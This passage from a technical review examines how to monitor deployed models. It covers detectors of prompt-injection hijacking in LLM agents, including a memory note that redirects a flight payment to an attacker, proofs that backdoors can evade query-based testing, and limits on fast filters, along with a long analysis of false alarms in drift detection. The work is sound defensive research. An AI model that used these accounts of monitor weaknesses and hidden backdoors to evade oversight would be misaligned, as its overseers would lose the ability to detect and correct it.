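No detector trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo. Word counts suggest that this is because the detectors learned wording specific to AgentDrift. The token "2026" appears in 74% of AgentDrift's ordinary training records but in only 5% of the hijacked ones, because the program that generated the data used a different template for each category. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed attack phrases appears in 99.6% of the hijacked records and in none of the ordinary ones. Each benchmark therefore contains telltale text, like "I hate you", that lets a detector score almost perfectly without recognising what a hijacked agent does. Word frequencies alone give an AUC of 0.999 even though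 they ignore the order of the steps, which weakens the claim that DriftNet succeeds by using that order.

Abbasi and colleagues next calculated what would happen if only 2% of records contained an attack. They set the threshold of the detector with tool counts so that it flagged 80% of the attacks in the training data. On test data it flagged 77.1% of attacks and 19.2% of other records. At a 2% attack rate its precision is

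$$\frac{0.02\times0.771}{0.02\times0.771+0.98\times0.192}=0.076,$$

or about 12 false alarms for every correct one, despite an AUC of 0.879. Precision also depends on which harmless records the detector sees. It rises to 0.117 if they are all ordinary and falls to 0.039 if they all look suspicious.

New tools caused a different failure. Hiding all the tool names from a network that reads the sequence of tool calls lowered its AUC from 0.936 to 0.674 and raised its false alarm rate from 4.5% to 73.7%. The network had a placeholder for unknown tools, but the placeholder had not appeared in its training data, so its response to it was arbitrary. Replacing a fifth of the tool names with the placeholder during training kept the false alarm rate between 5% and 7%, although the AUC still fell to 0.794.

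Embeddings worked better with new tools, because an unfamiliar tool's name still gets a meaningful position among the familiar ones. When the researchers held out a whole field of work, such as medicine or banking, with all its tools, the detector with step embeddings kept an AUC between 0.904 and 0.959, but its threshold did not carry over. In web tasks the false alarm rate rose from 0.1% to 10.6%, and in banking the recall fell to 34.5%. A retailer would therefore have to check the threshold on its own traffic even if the detector still ranked records well.

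One monitor, Meta's AlignmentCheck, worked on both benchmarks without training on either. It uses a large language model to check whether the agent's latest action serves a goal that the user did not set. With a Llama model, it reached an AUC of 0.856 on AgentDrift and 0.930 on AgentDojo. It compares actions with the user's request instead of with past traffic, which may be why it worked on both. At a 2% attack rate, though, its built-in alarm rule would have a precision of only 7.3% on AgentDrift and 9.6% on AgentDojo. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 in place of Llama, precision was 5.4% on AgentDrift and 32% on AgentDojo.

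These results come from one pair of benchmarks, and the detectors were trained on AgentDrift and tested on AgentDojo, but not the reverse. AgentDojo supplied only 392 ordinary records, and a single model produced 81% of the hijacked ones. Meta may also have refined AlignmentCheck with AgentDojo in mind. These limitations do not account for the poor performance of the detectors trained on AgentDrift, because the same designs worked on AgentDojo when trained on its data.

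The most unusual item may also not be the harmful one. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight using five stored notes. A routine-looking note directs the payment to an attacker, while a harmless one looks strange, so measuring each note's distance from normal notes would flag the wrong one. *DriftGuard* instead neutralises one note at a time and replays the task to see whether the harmful action disappears. This tests the cause directly, but five notes require five replays, so *DriftGuard* uses the replays only to train a faster model that estimates the result.

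### Whether detection is easier than resistance

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, for one type of attack, recognising a suspicious input is only slightly easier than handling it correctly. This weakens one reason for monitoring for attacks, which is that detection seems easier. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it, such as a photograph with tiny changes to its pixels. A detector is robust up to a distance $\epsilon$ if it classifies the original correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within that distance.

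Tramèr shows how to turn such a detector into a classifier that never rejects an input and is robust up to $\epsilon/2$. Suppose an attacker moves an original input $x$ to $\hat x$, at most $\epsilon/2$ away.

1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If it accepts the input, return its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for an input that the detector accepts, and return the label of that input.

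The search always succeeds, because the original $x$ lies within the search area and the detector accepts it. The label is also correct, because every point in the search area is at most $\epsilon/2+\epsilon/2=\epsilon$ from $x$, and within that distance the detector correctly labels every input it accepts. Conversely, a classifier that is robust up to $\epsilon/2$ yields a detector that is robust up to $\epsilon$.

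The theorem can be used to check published claims. When Tramèr wrote, the best image classifiers trained without extra data were about 79% accurate on CIFAR-10 when each pixel value could change by up to 4/255. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 would imply that a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists, which would have been a breakthrough. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and 12 implied robustness far beyond that of the best known classifiers. Other researchers had already broken many of them.

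The search in the second step would take far too long in practice, so a good detector could still take less computing power to run than a good classifier. But Tramèr argues that robustness seems to depend more on the amount of training data than on computing power, and the construction needs no additional data. The theorem covers only small changes to inputs with one correct label. A prompt injection can add whole paragraphs, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to ZEDD or DriftNet.

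In later theoretical work that accounts for each side's computing power, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove that every learnable classification task has either a single attack that fools all much weaker defenders and looks natural to them, or a defence that withstands all much weaker attackers, or both. "Much weaker" means having roughly the square root of the other side's computing resources, such as a million operations against a trillion. The theorem does not establish which of these exists for the retailer's sorter.

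For tasks with many acceptable answers, such as writing text, the researchers construct a case with a slightly smaller gap in resources where neither alternative holds. In this case, a defender that does extra computation after seeing the input is provably stronger than any fixed model. This supports doing more computation on individual inputs than a single embedding requires.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no filter much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. Most embedding monitors are this fast. They prove a similar result for filtering outputs. The models in the proofs are artificial, so a fast filter may still be useful for a particular model, even though none can be guaranteed to work for every model.

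A tester may be unable to find hidden behaviours by asking questions. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) report in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* that Shafi Goldwasser and others showed in 2022 that someone can insert a backdoor such that a tester who can only query the model has no feasible way to find an input on which it misbehaves. Even without such a backdoor, a rare trigger is hard to find by chance. If one prompt in a million contains it, ten random questions a day have at most a 0.4% chance of including it within a year. Canary questions that a monitor sends on their own therefore offer little protection. Zanbaghi and colleagues' canaries avoid this problem because they share a prompt with the user's text, including any trigger in it.

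Christiano and colleagues study this easier situation, in which the monitor sees the suspicious input when it arrives. In their model, an attacker starts with a normal function and receives a randomly chosen trigger. The attacker then builds a function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which pair it received.

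With unlimited computing power, the defender can learn from the function's answers to other inputs what its answer to the input being checked should be. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and rejects the input if the function's actual answer differs from the vote. The chance of failure is roughly proportional to $d\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of answers that were altered and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns the class of functions can represent. If $d$ is one million, the method is reliable only when far fewer than one in a million answers are altered. A behaviour that appears more often could be part of what the function had learned.

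With realistic computing power, whether a defence is possible depends on the type of model. An efficient defence exists for every class of functions that a program can learn efficiently, and one for small decision trees takes no longer than running the tree once. For general programs of moderate size, there is a proof, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works, even if the defender can read the whole program.

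## How often alarms are right

A monitor helps the retailer only while staff read its alarms, and they will stop reading them if most are false. In the interviews behind *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), machine-learning engineers complained most often about false alarms. Many had put an alert on every input and output column. One described people "getting bombed with these alerts", and some teams silenced them, at the risk of missing a real decline. A later version of the study, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024), lists muting alerts among engineers' bad habits.

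### Many tests, repeated every day

Suppose the retailer's monitor records 14 features of each message, such as its length, its channel and the hour it arrived, and tests each feature every day at the 5% level. If nothing has changed and the features are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is

$$1-0.95^{14}\approx 0.51.$$

Staff would get a false alarm on about 15 days of a quiet month, although each test works exactly as designed.

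The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. A feature then triggers an alarm only if its p-value is below $0.05/14\approx0.0036$. The chance of at least one false alarm is never more than the sum of the chances for each feature, so the daily false alarm rate is at most 5%, even if the features are related. That can still produce one or two false alarms in a month without drift. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 30 days below 5%, the retailer has to divide by all 420 tests, which gives a threshold of 0.00012.

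Correcting for multiple tests makes real changes harder to detect. If a single test at the 5% level would detect a shift in one feature's average 80% of the time, it would detect the same shift about 46% of the time after correction for 14 tests, and about 15% of the time after correction for 420. To get back to 80%, the retailer would need windows with 1.8 times as many messages for 14 tests, or 2.8 times as many for 420.

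A milder option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged features that have not changed. Seldon's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov*, a documentation page for the Alibi Detect monitoring library, describes both corrections. The milder one sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/14, the next with twice that, and so on. If seven of the 14 features have a p-value of 0.02, Bonferroni flags none, but the milder correction flags all seven because the seventh p-value is below its threshold of $7\times0.05/14=0.025$. The milder correction therefore suits changes that move many features a little.

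Correcting for the number of features tested does not correct for repeating the tests over time. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) examines repeated testing on changes whose true size lies right at the alarm threshold. A monitor that recalculated an ordinary confidence interval after every block of data reached a firm verdict in 63% of runs, and the verdicts split almost evenly between the two possible answers. A version built on betting scores, like those in the risk monitors described earlier, withheld a verdict in these cases. The paper gives two different figures for the resulting delay, 20% longer in the text and 1.8 to 2.6 times as long in a figure caption.

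### Why most alarms can be false

When real changes are rare, most drift alarms can be false even if the false alarm rate is low, as with detectors of hijacked agents. Suppose 20 of 1,000 days have a real change. The table shows what staff would see with four monitors.

| Recall | False alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 100% | 5% | 20 | 49 | 29% |
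| 90% | 1% | 18 | 10 | 65% |
| 100% | 51% | 20 | 502 | 4% |

Raising recall to 100% hardly improves precision, while cutting the false alarm rate to 1% more than doubles it. At 90% recall, the retailer's false alarm rate must be no higher than about 1.8% for at least half of the alarms to be right. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about programs that look for break-ins on computer networks, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the factor that limits their performance.

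A simple way to reduce false alarms is to alert staff only after two alarming days in a row. If the days were independent, this would cut a false alarm rate of 5% to 0.25%, and staff would still hear about a lasting change a day later. But the monitor compares both days with the same March sample. If that sample contained unusually few long messages, every later day would look different from it, and a second alarm would add little evidence of drift.

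### Five detectors over 30 quiet days

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) counted false alarms in simulated months, using about 30,000 rows with 14 features from a census table on income. Each day's batch was a random sample from the reference distribution, so every alarm was false. Singh tried batches of 50 to 500 rows and repeated each month with five random seeds. Singh then measured detection by gradually shifting the age column by 5 to 20 years over ten days.

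The five detectors were the stability index with a threshold of 0.2, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, MMD, a classifier test with an AUC threshold of 0.6, and LSDD, which directly estimates the difference between two distributions. The table gives the average number of days out of 30 with a false alarm. The last column gives the share of drift days on which each detector raised an alarm for the 20-year shift, with batches of 200.

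| Detector | Batch of 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 | Drift days detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability index | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 84% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 74% |
| Classifier test | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 46% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0% |

With batches of 200, the index had a false alarm rate of 5.3%, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test had a rate of 0.7%. If 2% of days had a change as large as the 20-year shift, 24% of the index's alarms would be right, compared with 73% of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test's.

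Sampling noise explains much of the index's failure with the smallest batches. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations of the index with ten equal bins and no change in the data. The index reached 0.25, the usual threshold for rebuilding a credit model, in 23.6% of samples of 50, 0.9% of samples of 100 and almost none of 200. If 14 independent features are checked daily and each has a 23.6% chance of a false alarm, 98% of days will have at least one false alarm.

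Noise does not explain the result for batches of 150. By the chi-square approximation, the score for one feature with ten bins should exceed 0.2 about once in 2,300 tests, so 14 features should cause a false alarm about once in five months. Singh counted 12 alarms in one month. The approximation underestimates the false-alarm rate for small samples, but not by nearly enough to account for the difference.

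Rare values are a likely cause. Suppose 2% of reference rows have a certain value and none of today's rows do. Programs usually replace the zero with a small number to keep the index finite. If that number is 0.0001, the empty bin alone adds about 0.105 to the index, more than half of the permitted 0.2. A column with several rare values can therefore trigger false alarms in batches that would be large enough if the bins were evenly filled. Singh's advice to use at least 200 rows may not hold for other data.

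Fixed thresholds also miss real shifts when batches are large. In Potgieter and colleagues' simulations, a real shift with a true index of 0.1 reached the 0.25 threshold in 25% of samples of 100 but only 0.03% of samples of 500. They propose that a bank state the largest change it will accept, such as five percentage points in any risk category, and then test whether the actual change exceeds that limit. The threshold then adjusts to the sample size and the number of categories.

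### A correction that changed nothing

Singh's tables show identical figures with and without the Bonferroni correction, for all three tests that Singh corrected and at all ten batch sizes. Singh nevertheless writes that the correction greatly reduced false alarms and made the tests less sensitive. The corrected threshold is also wrong. Singh gives it as about 0.007 for 14 features, which is roughly twice the correct value of 0.05/14.

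Default settings may partly explain why the supposedly uncorrected test did not raise false alarms on about 15 days a month. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector in Alibi Detect, one of the libraries Singh used, applies the Bonferroni correction by default, according to Seldon's *alibi_detect.cd.ks*.

Even a properly corrected test at the 5% level should raise about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days. In Singh's tables, the average over the ten batch sizes is only 0.22 for Kolmogorov–Smirnov, 0.18 for MMD and 0.34 for LSDD. A threshold of 0.007 would give between 0.2 and 0.3, so this stricter threshold was probably used for both sets of results.

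A correction for 14 features makes no sense for MMD, because Seldon's source code calculates a single p-value for all the features together. It uses 100 random splits by default, as Singh did, so the p-value moves in steps of 0.01. With a threshold of 0.007, the detector raises an alarm only if none of the 100 splits gives an MMD as large as the observed one. By chance this happens about once in 101 tests, or 0.3 times in 30 days.

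The study reports no detection rates for the corrected tests, so its tables do not support its claim that correction reduces sensitivity, though the claim is true in general. Its finding that MMD never detected the shift in age is also weak evidence about MMD itself, because Singh's list of preparation steps does not include rescaling the columns. One column of the census table is a sampling weight, with values typically in the hundreds of thousands. Without rescaling, this column dominates the distance between any two rows, and a 20-year difference in age barely affects the distance.

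A stability index with a fixed threshold can raise an alarm every day on small batches of unchanged data. That finding is solid, but the other comparisons rest on one data set and a shift in one column. The simulated days were random samples from the same table, with no weekends or holidays, so a live monitor would probably raise more false alarms than the simulation did.

### Detectors that watch the model's errors

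Oda tested detectors that monitor a model's mistakes, using artificial streams of 20,000 items. Some streams never changed, and the others changed once, halfway through. At default settings, ADWIN raised a false alarm in 18% of runs, DDM in 65%, and EDDM, a variant of DDM, in every run.

Oda then looked for settings that gave no false alarms on unchanged streams. He found none for DDM or EDDM among those he tried. The Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, gave no false alarms only when its threshold was so high that it missed every change in one family of streams. ADWIN still missed 60% of the changes in that family.

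An alarm can also be right that something has changed but suggest the wrong response. Oda's own monitor tries to tell input drift from concept drift. It trains one classifier to tell old items from new using only the inputs, and another using the inputs and the correct answers. If $Z$ records whether an item is old or new, the information that the data contain about $Z$ splits into two parts:

$$I(Z;X,Y)=I(Z;X)+I(Z;Y\mid X).$$

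The first part measures input drift. The second part is zero if the correct answer for each input has stayed the same, so a clear gain from adding the answers indicates concept drift. On a stream with only input drift, a policy of retraining after every alarm used 2,000 labels to raise accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%, while a policy of retraining only after concept drift used no labels.

This monitor raised no false alarms in 40 runs, detected all 30 changes and identified the type of each correctly. Oda, who designed both the method and the test, points out that with 40 runs the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 9% per run. The method also needs correct labels. When he delayed them by 1,000 items, it detected concept drift 1,000 items later.

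### Known changes in real data

Artificial streams tend to be simpler than real ones, but nobody knows the true dates of change in most real streams. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, presented at the KDD data-mining conference, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) added changes at known points to seven real data sets, including electricity prices, gas-sensor readings and weather records. They first shuffled each data set to remove any existing drift, then inserted a single change at a random point between 50% and 80% of the way through. They repeated this 50 times for each kind of change.

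The researchers changed the data in four ways: they dropped many of the items in one class, relabelled one class as another, rearranged the input columns, and removed every item in which a chosen feature was above its median. Each change was either abrupt or gradual. In gradual changes, the chance that an item had the new form rose steadily from 0 to 1.

An alarm counted as correct if it came after the change began and no more than a set number of items after the change ended. This limit ranged from 500 to 2,500 items, depending on the data set. For the longest streams, a gradual change also took 2,500 items, so a correct alarm could come up to 5,000 items after the change began, which is 25 days at the retailer's 200 messages a day.

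For each of the seven data sets, the researchers tried 30 random configurations of each detector on the other six, kept the one with the best F1 score, and tested it on the data set they had left out. Tuning improved most of the 14 detectors. The retailer would also have to tune a monitor on other data, because it has no dated changes of its own.

SEED, STEPD and ABCD did best overall. Here, all three compared the classifier's recent record of mistakes with its older record. The table gives their precision and recall for gradual changes.

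| Gradual change | SEED precision | SEED recall | STEPD precision | STEPD recall | ABCD precision | ABCD recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature above median removed | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Columns rearranged | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| One class made rarer | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| One class relabelled | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

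Even in the easiest case, only about a third of the alarms from the best detectors were right. Abrupt changes were easier to detect. SEED's recall ranged from 0.29 for removed items to 0.93 for rearranged columns, and its F1 score from 0.24 to 0.61. F1 scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.53 for STEPD and from 0.11 to 0.51 for ABCD. The paper reports delay only as rankings in a chart, without the number of items each detector needed.

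Some of these figures are close to chance. Averaged over the seven data sets, the scoring window for a gradual change covers about 11% of the stream, so an alarm at a random moment would be right about 11% of the time. The detector GMA had a recall of 1.00 for every kind of gradual change because it raised alarms all the time, but its precision was only 7% or 8%. SEED and STEPD also had a precision near 11% on removed items, though runs without any alarm may have lowered their averages.

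Precision in this benchmark also depends on the length of the quiet period. Suppose a detector raises one correct alarm and two false ones on a stream of 50,000 items, for a precision of 33%. On a stream twice as long with the same single change, it would raise about four false alarms, and its precision would drop to 20%. The retailer should therefore take the false alarm rate from such a test and calculate precision from how often its own traffic changes.

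When the columns were gradually rearranged, a version of ABCD that monitors only the inputs had the highest precision, 0.66. It detected almost none of the other changes. It could not detect the relabelled class, because relabelling doesn't change the inputs, but cutting off the upper half of a feature changes them drastically. ABCD may have missed this change because it monitors the error from compressing and reconstructing the data, and the remaining items may be as easy to reconstruct as before.

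The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark has limits. Shuffling removes daily and weekly cycles, which cause many false alarms in practice, and the detectors received each correct label immediately. Most of the tests used a single classifier, a Hoeffding tree. The researchers tried four others on one data set and found the ranking of detectors largely unchanged, but their table shows that the Page–Hinkley test was an exception. Its F1 score rose from 0.02 with the tree, one of the lowest, to 0.78 with an ensemble called OzaBoost, which tied it for second place.

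### How scoring rules change the ranking

*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (November 2026) focuses its criticism on this dependence. It compares three detectors on the same artificial stream and changes only the classifier whose errors they monitor. The scores are mean time ratios, which combine false alarms, delay and missed changes.

| Classifier | ADWIN | CUSUM | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 10.4 | 14.2 | 29.6 |
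| Hoeffding tree | 8.8 | 40.4 | 1.1 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 7.2 | 22.9 | 14.4 |

DDM ranks first with naive Bayes and last with the Hoeffding tree. Even when it ranked first, it missed 70% of the changes, which its score does not show.

The share of alarms that are right also depends on how repeated alarms are counted. Suppose a detector raises three alarms soon after a change and one at a quiet time. If all three alarms after the change count as correct, as in Cerqueira and colleagues' precision, the share is 75%. If the two repeats are left out, it is 50%, and if they count as false, it is 25%. The November paper favors leaving them out, because they usually concern the same event.

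Its proposed score is the product of the share of changes detected, the share of counted alarms that are right, and one minus the average delay as a fraction of the scoring window. A detector that finds eight of ten changes, raises two false alarms and has an average delay of a quarter of the window would score $0.8\times0.8\times0.75=0.48$.

The researchers applied the score to ten detectors on 16 data sets. To keep the classifier from affecting the ranking, they used a simple one that stores only the most recent items and gives each new item the most common class among similar stored items. No detector was best on every measure. ADWIN found the most changes but was prone to false alarms. Page–Hinkley and DDM raised few false alarms but were slow.

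Page–Hinkley's overall score was competitive, whereas Cerqueira and colleagues had found it ineffective with any settings. The two benchmarks differ in data, classifiers, tuning and scoring, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results. The November paper used every detector's default settings, which may have put some at a disadvantage. It also made the scoring window as long as its classifier's memory, which suits that classifier but has no particular relevance to a retailer. A team choosing a detector from either ranking would first need to check that the test resembled its own system.

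### Detection rates without quiet windows

Window size matters for embeddings too. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) compared two open-source toolkits, Alibi Detect and NannyML, on aerial photographs. They trained networks on one collection and applied them to two others with the same kinds of scene. The shift was harmful, reducing the accuracy of the smallest network, ResNet-18, from 98% to 84% on one of the new collections.

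The researchers passed the network's internal embeddings to four detectors from each toolkit, in windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. Detection rates generally rose with window size. Alibi Detect's Cramér–von Mises test detected the shift consistently even with 16 images, while NannyML's Hellinger distance, which compares histograms, did poorly with small windows.

ResNet-18 describes each image with 512 numbers. If a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test were run on each number at the 5% level, and the tests were independent, at least one would almost always raise an alarm, even if nothing had changed. A Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each test to about 0.0001, but small windows then reveal only large changes. With 16 images and a large reference set, an alarm requires a gap of more than a half between the cumulative curves for at least one number. With 64 images, a gap of just over a quarter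 is enough.

The comparison cannot show how often the toolkits' alarms are right, because it reports results only for windows from the new collections. A detector that always raised an alarm would get a perfect score. Testing the same detectors on windows of held-out photographs from the original collection would have given their false alarm rates.

The researchers give false alarm rates for six methods that score one image at a time. At a recall of 95%, the methods also flagged between 83% and 88% of the ordinary images. They need no window and mostly take less than a millisecond per image, but at that threshold their alarms would be little use to a drone operator.

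### Real changes with known dates

None of these studies tested a deployed language model or any other text system. Naveed and colleagues found that the evidence on monitoring generative AI comes mostly from grey literature and vendors' claims. Of the data used here, only the insect recordings combine natural measurements with documented changes, and those changes came from a controlled temperature schedule. For text, a test on embeddings also depends on the embedding model's training, as Seldon's documentation mentions, so a false alarm rate measured with one model may not hold for another.

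A company could collect the missing data by keeping a dated log. The retailer, for example, would record every product launch, courier strike, policy change, edit to the model's instructions and vendor update, and when each took effect. The people keeping the log should not see the monitors' alarms, or they may search harder for causes on days with an alarm. Several monitors, with settings fixed in advance, would run on the same traffic for a year without alerting anyone.

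The log would give real changes with known dates. Vendors' updates are especially useful because their release notes often give a date. Alarms on the days between changes would give a false alarm rate under normal weekly cycles. Some of those alarms would reflect changes that nobody wrote down, so reviewers would have to read a sample of the messages before calling an alarm false.

If about half of a monitor's alarms are right, it takes roughly 100 alarms to estimate its precision to within ten percentage points. At one alarm a month, that is a year of data from eight or nine companies. The false-alarm rate can be estimated sooner, because quiet days are more common than alarms. If a monitor raised no false alarms on 300 independent quiet days, its true false-alarm rate would be below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Successive days are rarely independent, so in practice it would take longer.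 Companies could share the daily drift scores, the alarms and the dated log without releasing customers' private messages.
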